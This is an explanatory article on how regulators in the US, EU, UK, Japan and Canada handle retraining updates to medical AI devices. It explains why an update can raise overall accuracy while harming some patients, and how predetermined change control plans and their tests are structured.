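# Regulating updates to medical AI that help most patients and give some worse answers

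## How an update can help most patients and harm some

Medical AI models are programs that use patterns in the records or images of earlier patients to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease. Hospitals use them to read scans, warn of sepsis and predict complications after surgery. Regulators generally treat such a program as a medical device and authorise it for an intended use, meaning a stated medical purpose and kind of patient. It can change more than most devices once it is on the market, because its maker can retrain it on new data and send the new version to every hospital that uses it.

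Makers usually judge an update by an average, such as the share of patients who get a right answer. That share can rise even if the new version misdiagnoses some patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly. Sometimes a whole group of patients gets worse answers than before. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of this harm to allow and who must check for it.

### From a score to a decision

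Many of these models first produce a number. A model for ovarian tumours, for example, uses the patient's age, the size of the tumour, a blood marker and some ultrasound findings to estimate the probability that the tumour is malignant. A doctor can weigh that number directly, but often a score at or above a fixed threshold triggers an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% as a common threshold for ovarian tumours, with surgery advised at or above it.

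The same model can feed different kinds of output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their approaches, illustrates this with a thermometer in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The thermometer can display a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal", or a yes or no for fever. A change of a tenth of a degree hardly matters when the display shows degrees, but it can reverse a yes-or-no answer. For the same reason, a small shift in a risk score can matter a great deal to a patient near a threshold.

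To find out whether an answer is right, testers compare it with a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth (for a tumour, usually the laboratory's examination of the tissue). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Four other measures recur in this field:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. When it falls, the model misses more disease.
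- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged. When it falls, more healthy people go through needless tests, worry and treatment.
- AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any threshold.
- Calibration is the match between predicted risks and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the patients with a score of 0.8 go on to have the event.

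A model can rank patients by risk well but estimate their actual risks badly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes models for acute kidney injury that ranked patients about as well as ever over nine years while their calibration got worse. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the decline, and a doctor who treated patients above a fixed risk threshold would have treated too many or too few.

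### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive model changes after release by learning from new data, either automatically or in versions that its maker releases. The two terms overlap, since a model that changes only in versions is locked between releases. IMDRF therefore separates models with no planned updates, models with discrete updates and models that update themselves. A discrete update gives safety checkers an obvious moment to compare the old version with the new one, but with a model that updates itself, somebody has to decide when to take a snapshot and what to capture in it.

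Even a model that is locked for good can get worse, because the world around it changes, as Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. The change can be in the patients, the equipment or medical practice. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the mix of patients changed, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the model had to be switched off for a time. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, describes a breast-screening model whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, though the model itself had not changed. Medical practice changes when, for example, a new guideline moves the line between healthy and diabetic, or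 a hospital adopts a new system of diagnostic codes.

Makers also update because they have more data than at launch, perhaps including conditions or scanners that were scarce in the first training set. So a regulator who refused every update would protect some patients from new errors but leave others, probably a growing number, with old ones.

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a maker tests the old and new versions of a diagnostic model on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. The groups might be men and women, or patients scanned on a common machine and patients scanned on a rare one. A split this uneven is realistic. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, and 91% of the cases were men.

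| | Patients | Old version right | New version right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 765 (85%) | 803 (89.2%) | +4.2 points |
| Group B | 100 | 85 (85%) | 77 (77%) | −8 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 880 (88%) | +3 points |

Overall accuracy rises by 3 points even though group B's accuracy falls by 8, because it is an average weighted by the size of each group. Group B is 10% of patients, so its loss lowers the average by only 0.8 points. The other 90% gain 4.22 points, which raises the average by about 3.8.

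In fact group B could have fared far worse without spoiling the headline figure. Group A gained 38 right answers. Group B could therefore have lost 37 of its 85, leaving the model wrong for more than half of the group, and overall accuracy would still have gone up slightly. (These counts stand in for the true rates. With only 100 patients in group B, a real test would also have to reckon with chance.)

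### Two kinds of harm

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined both terms in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper about general image recognition. The 38 extra right answers in group A are positive flips minus negative ones, so group A very probably has negative flips as well, though the table does not show how many. The patients affected may have nothing in common except that the new version is wrong about them, and nobody could have told them before the update that it would be.

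Group B has suffered a subgroup loss, which is a fall in performance for an identifiable group of patients. Unlike with scattered flips, someone could predict which patients are likely to get worse answers and act on it, for instance by warning doctors or keeping the old version for those patients.

The line between scattered harm and harm to an identifiable group is not firm. Scattered flips cluster in difficult cases, so a tester with several versions of a model can often identify the patients whose answers are unstable, though not predict which way each answer will go after the next update. A group is identifiable only if someone has recorded the relevant fact about its members and has enough of them to study. Davis and colleagues could compare Black and White patients over time, but had too few patients of any other race. If an update had harmed one of those smaller groups, the harm would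 have looked randomly scattered across the hospital system.

A subgroup loss is different from a widening gap. If group A gains ten points and group B gains two, the gap between them grows, which may well be unfair, but group B is still better served on average than before. In the 1,000-patient example, group B is worse served than it was before the update.

### Why an update changes answers that were right

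An update can make some answers worse partly because training involves chance. Training a neural network, the kind of model behind most image analysis, starts from internal numbers that are at least partly random and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average error on the training cases. Many different end points have about the same average error but get different cases wrong, and nothing in the ordinary procedure steers a new training run towards the old one's end point. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same everyday photographs from different random starts. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses balance, replacing one network with the other would produce a negative flip on about one image in twenty without improving overall accuracy.

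The same thing happens with models that read medical images, to a degree that depends heavily on the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of cases on which models in the same set gave conflicting answers ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. Almost no model's accuracy differed from that of the best model in its set by more than chance could explain.

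In practice, an update seldom repeats the same training procedure with only a new random start. The maker also changes how the model is built, and that seems to matter more. Barreñada and colleagues built 59,400 ovarian-cancer models, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the training data. The average AUROC was good, at 0.92 to 0.93, but at the 10% threshold for surgery, about one model in nine gave the average patient a different decision from the majority. More training data hardly reduced this disagreement. With 10,000 training patients, models still disagreed with the majority 11% of the time when all these choices varied, compared with about 1% when only the random sample of patients varied.

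Greater accuracy reduces this sort of disagreement, since a model with fewer errors has less room to differ from another good model, but it does not eliminate it. When Yan and colleagues replaced an early image network with a far more accurate one, 3% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem when the only reason for the update was new training data. Plain retraining produced negative flips even as accuracy improved.

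An update can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. A maker who wants to add new cases would ideally retrain the model on all the cases, old and new. Often that is impossible, because the old images belong to hospitals that no longer share them or because the computation takes too long. The easier alternative is to continue training on the new cases alone. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the adjustments then serve only the new cases and overwrite what the model learned from the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment in *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026), retraining a whole model on a new type of image cut its accuracy on kidney CT scans from 99.05% to 26.67%.

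No competent maker would release that version. Milder cases are the worrying ones, where the model forgets a disease subtype, a rare condition or a particular population. Guan and colleagues list all three as possible blind spots. If group B consists of patients scanned on an older machine, and the new training images all come from newer machines, forgetting alone could explain the group's 8 lost answers.

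An update can also change answers without any new learning, by moving the alert threshold. Suppose the maker of a model that predicts hospital readmission raises the threshold from 9% to 10%. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have scores in between, and 4 of those 40 will be readmitted, roughly as a well-calibrated model would predict. The update removes false alarms for 36 patients and correct warnings for the other 4. Accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points, but the 4 patients who now get a wrong answer are all people the alert was meant to identify.

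Rescaling the scores without moving the threshold has the same effect, and makers routinely do this to restore calibration. A simple rescaling keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. In the study by Davis and colleagues, six such recalibrations over ten years returned the readmission model's accuracy and calibration to their starting levels or better, but its sensitivity ended lower than it started.

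The remaining cause is the make-up of the new training data. Because training reduces average error, a group with a tenth of the cases has about a tenth of the influence on the result. Where two groups need different treatment, the model will tend to suit the larger one. Davis and colleagues think this likely explains why updates to their pneumonia model improved calibration more for men, who outnumbered women ten to one, than for women. This is only a tendency, since updates to the readmission model narrowed the gap in accuracy between the sexes.

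Adding more training data is not a reliable remedy. Data from another hospital reflect that hospital's scanners, habits and mix of patients, and Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off between the benefit of a larger training set and the harm from a less suitable one. This harm can affect the worst-served group. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second dataset lowered accuracy for that group in 43% of cases, even though the extra data came from the site where the researchers tested the model.

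*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care records, found that the number of patients from a group in the added data was a poor guide to whether that group would gain. At one hospital, every added source of data raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". A maker who recruits more group B patients for the next training set can reasonably hope that this will help them, but still has to test the new version on group B to find out whether it does.

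## Deciding whether an update needs new permission

A maker that has retrained a model must decide whether a regulator has to see the new version before release. Usually the maker decides this alone, by comparing the change with a legal test. It then either documents the change internally and releases the update, or applies for permission and waits. Some countries also allow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. Once a regulator has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

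### Which software is a device in the United States

The decision arises only for software that the law treats as a medical device. In the United States a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can meet that definition. In 2016, however, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help a doctor or nurse decide what to do. An excluded program must meet four conditions:

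- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the program.

A model that reads mammograms fails the condition about images, so it is a device. A model that predicts complications from a patient's records is harder to classify, because a doctor often cannot see how it reached its score. Scott Gottlieb, who led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, from 2017 to 2019, thought the agency was wrong about which software should count as a device. In AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he warned that adding AI to an electronic record system could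 make the entire system count as a device.

The FDA has since moved some way towards his position. Goodman and Morgan (2026) report in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that the agency relaxed its guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026. One change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against programs that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

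An update can turn an excluded program into a device. If the maker adds image analysis, for example, the new version needs authorisation for the first time. But the maker does not have to make a device filing for retraining that keeps the program within the exclusion, regardless of how many patients get worse answers.

### The US test for a changed device

Devices reach the US market by three main routes, and the route determines the test for later changes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices, and the maker has to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

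The maker of a device on the 510(k) or De Novo route must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The threshold is lower for a PMA device because the rule omits the word "significantly". The maker must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness.

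The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets the 510(k) test. Because the test covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, a maker whose risk assessment finds that possibility must file even if the new version then passes every routine test. Good test results can confirm a decision not to file, but they cannot replace the risk assessment. If a result is unexpected, the maker has to reconsider that decision.

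A maker who changes a device to significantly improve clinical outcomes will probably have to file, just like one whose change might do harm. This suits medical AI, where an update that improves results for most patients can also mean worse results for others.

The maker has to compare each update with the version the FDA most recently cleared. Suppose a maker releases four updates without filing, and each lowers accuracy for the same group of patients by 2 percentage points. Each loss looks minor compared with the previous version, but the maker has to judge the fourth update by the full 8-point loss since the cleared version. The maker also has to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, so it cannot avoid a filing by dividing a large change into small ones.

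The FDA then takes the maker through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, a new 510(k) is probably unnecessary.
2. Does the change only restore the device to the specifications of the last cleared version? Again, a filing is probably unnecessary.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require new safeguards against such harm? If so, the maker probably has to file.
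4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably has to file.

If none of these indicates that a filing is needed, the maker documents its reasoning and keeps the record. The FDA warns that "code maintenance" and similar work can have unexpected effects, even though it is not meant to alter what a device does.

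### Applying the test to a retrained model

Retraining a diagnostic model will often lead to a new 510(k). Under the third question, serious harm includes an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment and death, and a missed cancer can easily lead to one of these. The fourth question also applies, because accuracy is about as closely tied to a diagnostic model's intended use as any specification could be.

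Still, the maker has to use judgement, because the FDA sets no number for "significantly". The agency acknowledges that it and makers sometimes interpret the word differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a maker who looked only at the average might call a gain of 3 points modest, document it and release the update. That decision would be much harder to justify if the maker had measured group B separately and seen its loss of 8 points. None of the four questions is about differences between groups of patients, so whether the update goes to the FDA may depend on whether the maker has looked for such differences.

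Parts of the guidance also fit statistical models poorly. The FDA reasons that software tends to fail systematically, so ordinary statistics cannot give the probability of a failure. It advises makers who cannot estimate the probability of harm to consider only its severity. That makes sense for a programming error, but a tester can count how often a diagnostic model is wrong on a set of patients, and a maker might use that count to argue that a severe error is too rare to matter.

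When a model's risk estimates have drifted, its maker may recalibrate it by rescaling them, and argue that this only restores the device to its cleared specifications. But the readmission model that Davis and colleagues recalibrated never fully regained its sensitivity. Whether recalibration restores a device therefore depends on which measures its specifications include. Either way, the FDA expects the maker to assess the overall effect of the change.

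Even when an update needs no filing, makers must review, approve and record design changes, whether they call them patches, bug fixes or tweaks. FDA investigators can demand these records, but they may not inspect them until long after the update is released, if at all. A notice at the front of the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that these duties have followed the international quality standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026.

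That companion guidance covers labelling, so a maker who releases the update and adds a warning about group B has to assess two changes, the new model and the new warning. If either change requires a new 510(k), the maker probably has to file one.

### From locked models to authorised plans

The FDA's first authorisations of medical AI typically covered locked models. Makers could document minor changes themselves, but they generally had to apply again for a retraining that made a real difference to performance. A maker who wanted to retrain every few months therefore faced a series of applications. TechTarget overstates the rule when it says that any change to the data, the algorithm or the intended use meant applying again.

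In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing an alternative, which was the origin of the PCCP. A maker could describe in its original application the changes it expected to make and how it would control them, and the FDA would review this plan along with the device. The agency asked the public 18 questions and received a large response, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

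In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, published in *Science* in December 2019, Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticised the emphasis on locking models and planning changes. They called the choice between freezing a model and letting it learn "the update problem". They argued that locking a model does not keep it safe, because patients and medical practice change. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuously monitoring risks and less on planning future changes to the algorithm.

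They were right about locking, as the sepsis and mammography examples in the previous section show. But monitoring detects a harmful update only after some patients have received wrong answers. A plan with good tests can stop the update before release, so regulators have good reason to want both a plan and monitoring.

Congress gave PCCPs an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for changes consistent with it. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device does not function as intended under the plan. An update that departs from the plan is subject to the ordinary test.

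Section 515C also requires competitors who use an updated device as the benchmark for their own 510(k) to compare their product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a decline missed under one company's plan could become the standard for the next company's device.

The FDA issued detailed guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). Some doctors still think the system is too rigid. In *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, Dreyer and Hillis (2026) complain that the agency promised a more modern framework but then defended the current one when a petition argued that it was a poor match for the next generation of AI.

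### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the European Union, a maker has to consider two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers devices generally (a parallel regulation covers laboratory tests), and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Private organisations called notified bodies, which governments designate and supervise, carry out the assessments.

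For the riskiest devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions of use. As written, this rule is stricter than the US 510(k) test because it applies even if the effect would not be significant. For devices in the middle risk classes, the maker's formal duty is to tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices it covers. How much the maker reports about an individual retraining therefore depends partly on its arrangements with the notified body.

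The term "significant change" has a narrower use in European device law. Some devices are still on the market under certificates from before the 2017 regulation. They can stay until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, unless the maker significantly changes their design or intended purpose. European guidance gives a change of algorithm as an example of a significant change, so retraining an older product could oblige its maker to meet the 2017 regulation in full. This gives makers a reason not to update these devices, even when their accuracy is declining.

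Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment of the AI system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, as Annex IV requires.

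This resembles a PCCP, but it applies only under the AI Act. A planned retraining that needs no new assessment under that Act may still need the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation, which has no general exemption for planned changes. So for now, planning changes in advance helps a European maker less than an American one.

The AI Act's requirements for these devices do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by then comes under these duties only if a later update significantly changes its design.

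The European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations in December 2025. It would let makers agree on PCCPs with their notified bodies, which would close much of the gap with the United States. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, makers have to follow the rules described above.

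### The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which derive from older European law. If a device has a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, its maker must consult that body about substantial changes. But the 2002 rules put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products and no outside body has to review an update before release. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, and Great Britain accepts many devices with EU certificates, so the European tests also govern part of the UK market.

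The UK's 2002 rules do not cover PCCPs. The government said in 2022 that it intended to cover them in new legislation, and in 2023 the UK regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for such plans.

Japan provided for planned changes in its law earlier than most countries. A maker normally has to apply for approval to change an approved device, but only has to notify the authorities if the change is minor. Under IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), in force since 2020, the maker can ask the authorities to confirm a plan for future changes. When an update is ready and its results match the plan, the maker notifies the authorities instead of applying for approval again. The authorities therefore learn of each update, which they would not if the maker only kept an internal record.

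In Canada, whether an update needs new permission depends on the device's risk class. For classes III and IV, the two highest, the maker needs an amended licence before making a significant change, one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. For class II, the maker needs an amendment mainly when it changes the medical conditions or purposes for which it sells the device, so ordinary retraining may not require one. Health Canada accepts PCCPs for machine-learning devices under guidance it published in 2025.

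### A common set of principles

These differences are awkward for a company that wants to release the same model everywhere. One attempt to reduce them is *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published by IMDRF, the regulators' forum, on 6 August 2026. It adopts the five principles from 2023: a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and managed over the product's whole life.

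The main legal boundary is the device's original intended use, and under these principles a plan can cover only changes that stay within it. For example, a maker might use newer data to extend a model to more of the patient population for which it was already authorised, but could not use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease. The maker will probably also need permission to revise the plan, because the plan covers changes that would otherwise need permission, though some countries may allow minor edits.

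IMDRF also considers updates that differ between hospitals, or even between patients. Local updates could help a hospital where the general version works badly for its patients. They also leave several versions of the device in use at once, and some countries may not allow them.

The document is not binding, and IMDRF acknowledges that some countries may not accept these plans at all. Even with a shared format, countries differ on which changes need permission, so an update that belongs in one country's plan may be unnecessary in another's. The draft also caused friction with the United States. McCarty (2025), in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*, reported that it covered medical software in general and overlapped awkwardly with the FDA's separate policies. The public consultation was small, with 143 comments from 10 stakeholders (IMDRF, 2026).

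### One update in each jurisdiction

Suppose the model in the 1,000-patient example detects cancer, and its maker wants to release the retrained version everywhere without changing the intended use. Suppose also that the device's risk class in each place requires outside review of such changes.

| Jurisdiction | Test for the update | Without an authorised plan | With a plan that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
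| US, 510(k) or De Novo device | Could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Probably a new 510(k) | Release and keep records |
| US, PMA device | Does it affect safety or effectiveness? | PMA supplement | Release and keep records |
| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Could it affect safety and performance? | Approval from the notified body | Approval still needed |
| EU, AI Act (from August 2028) | Is it unplanned, and does it affect compliance? | New assessment if both are true | No new assessment under this Act |
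| Great Britain | Is it a substantial change? | Review by the approved body | Review still needed |
| Japan | Is it more than a minor change? | Application for approval | Notification |
| Canada, class III or IV | Could it reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness? | Amended licence | Release under the plan |

Without a plan, someone outside the company would probably examine this update in every jurisdiction, but might not notice the loss in group B. With a plan, the outcome in the United States and Canada depends almost entirely on the tests the regulator agreed to in advance. If the plan required only that overall accuracy stay at or above the old version's 85%, the update would pass by 3 points, and group B would get the worse version without further review.

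### Models that hospitals build themselves

Academic hospitals, like companies, build medical AI, training models on their own patients for use on their own wards. According to the researcher Weissman in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*, most of these hospitals consider such models exempt from FDA oversight because they believe it covers only firms marketing across state lines. If they are right, a hospital can retrain its own sepsis model every month without applying the FDA's test for changes.

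Gottlieb argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that these models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society that they support the plan (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

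There is a reasonable case for treating models differently when a hospital trains and uses them on its own patients. The hospital avoids some of the problems of moving a model between sites, and it can check the model's answers against its own records. But the team that built the update may also be the one that judges it, so a separate framework would need its own rule for when a retrained model must go to an independent reviewer.

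Gottlieb also has commercial interests in the field. In 2025, Healthcare Dive identified him as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI. It is unclear whether lighter rules for hospitals would benefit such companies, since hospitals' own models may compete with theirs.

Others have made arguments that count against a separate regime, though not in reply to the 2026 article. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommends a unified approach to health AI, whether the developer is a record-system vendor, an AI company or a researcher. This makes sense for patients, since a wrong answer does the same harm whoever retrained the model. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, called for more FDA oversight of AI tools when RAPS interviewed him about Gottlieb's earlier article in 2025.

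Cost is another objection. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) says many hospital systems cannot afford to evaluate AI thoroughly. If safety depends on local evaluation, patients near large academic centres will get better-checked models than patients elsewhere. The expert also thinks hospitals waste effort when they repeat the same evaluations without sharing what they learn. A framework limited to academic centres would at least place the duty on institutions more likely to have the staff for it, but would do little for other hospitals.

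UC Health, the University of California system that runs six academic health centres, proposes a more experimental approach in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). It calls for sandboxes, which are arrangements for trying out new technology under a regulator's supervision.

Weissman and his co-authors would instead borrow from the rules for clinical laboratories, where oversight increases with the complexity of a test and the harm a wrong result could do. Under those rules, a US laboratory that modifies an FDA-authorised test, a change similar to a model update, must itself establish how well the new version performs before it reports any patient's result. A similar rule would require hospitals to have evidence of how well each retrained model performs before using it, even where no regulator reviewed it.

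## Writing a predetermined change control plan

A maker that wants to retrain its model regularly without a new application each time has to choose the tests before it knows how the updates will turn out. In the United States, it writes them into a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into a description of the planned changes, a modification protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an impact assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

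The tests matter even more because the FDA does not intend to re-review updates that followed the plan, although it will want to know how the device now performs if the maker later applies for some other change. If the plan has no test for group B, the FDA may never ask for one.

### Describing the planned changes

For each change, the maker states which part of the device will change, why, how often, and what performance it expects. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. For example, "Retrain on scans from the same kinds of patient and scanner, to raise sensitivity from 85% to at least 88%" is closer to what the agency wants than "Improve the model with new data," which would be too vague.

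Retraining on new data fits a plan well if the patients are within the intended use and the type of input stays the same. A maker can also plan to support new scanners, add a limited new input such as the patient's age, or improve the model for patients whom the authorisation already covers but for whom the maker lacked data at launch. A maker that knows it has little data from group B patients at launch could therefore include an improvement for them in the plan from the start.

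A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it can rarely change the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients named in the labelling. This is because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe. It may accept some narrow changes to the indications, such as naming an extra device for use with the software.

The FDA illustrates these limits with six invented devices:

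| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to cut false alarms while keeping sensitivity close to the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable, instead of detecting it |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
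| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a condition on which data had been scarce | The same retraining with a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound software | Retraining that raises both sensitivity and specificity | A new claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
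| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection, if accuracy stays above a set level | Patients outside the intended use, or a new dosing regimen |

Some of the changes in the last column might have been acceptable in a different plan. The ultrasound device, for instance, was already authorised for children, but its maker needed a new application because it had not listed that change. A maker can only list the changes it foresees, however. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on the European Union's plan to adopt PCCPs, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply.

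### Automatic and local updates

The maker also has to state whether each change will be automatic or manual. In an automatic update, the software changes the model by itself. A manual update includes at least one step that needs a person, such as reviewing the test results. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the model can change. In a manual update, someone can notice an unexpected loss in group B and stop the release. For an automatic update, the maker would have to think of that check beforehand and build it into the software.

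Updates can also be global, with the same version for every hospital, or local. For local updates, the plan should explain which conditions justify a different version. The update in the ventilator example is local because the maker releases the retrained model only at the sites where it applies.

Local updates could help with the problem of group B. If its patients were all scanned on an older machine that only a few hospitals still use, the maker could update the AI at the other hospitals and leave those few on the old version. But the maker could do this only if the authorised plan already allowed local versions, and it would have to test, label and monitor each one.

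### The modification protocol

The FDA wants the maker to complete all four parts of the protocol for every planned change. It also suggests a table that links each change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

**Data management.** The maker explains where it will get new training and test data, which patients it will include, and how it will establish the right answer for each case. It has to keep the people developing the model from accessing the test data. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.

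Keeping test data separate from model development gets harder with each update. A maker that reuses the same test patients learns each time which versions do well on them, and can end up choosing a model that suits those patients better than others. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this and how they will replace old test data so that the tests reflect current patients and medical practice.

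**Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model can change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a set date or a fall in performance. It also explains how it will avoid overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that do not hold for other patients. The maker must separately justify any plan to change the model's architecture.

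**Performance evaluation.** The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria (the results an update must achieve) in advance. It must compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. The tests should also cover aspects of performance the change was not meant to affect. For example, the FDA asks how the maker will ensure that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much.

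**Update procedures.** The maker describes how it will deliver the new version to hospitals, what it will tell them and how it will monitor the results. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and summarise the current version's performance. It also suggests that makers consider whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether users can decline the update, and whether the maker has criteria for rolling it back. Not all of these questions will apply to every device.

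### When an update fails its tests

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails a test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record it and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Corrupted image files might be such a cause, but a real fall in accuracy would not.

The guidance sets no limit on how many retrained versions a maker may try. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tests 20 such versions, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Results on the same test patients are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but more attempts would still make it more likely that an unacceptable version passes. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts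 on each set of test data.

A maker deviates from the plan if it releases a version that failed its tests, or if it tests an update with methods that aren't in the protocol. In most cases, it needs a new application before releasing such an update. If it releases the update without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are legal terms for products that a company may not ship between US states. The FDA can then take legal action, including seizing the product or seeking an injunction.

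A maker can shelve a failed update, or apply for permission for a change the plan would have covered, without deviating from the plan. But if an update fails the test for group B, the maker cannot simply relax that test. The FDA expects most revisions to a plan to need its authorisation, because they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the current device with a version that includes only one of the planned changes, and repeats this for each change. The maker describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. The assessment also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a model might work with a new scanner before retraining but not after.

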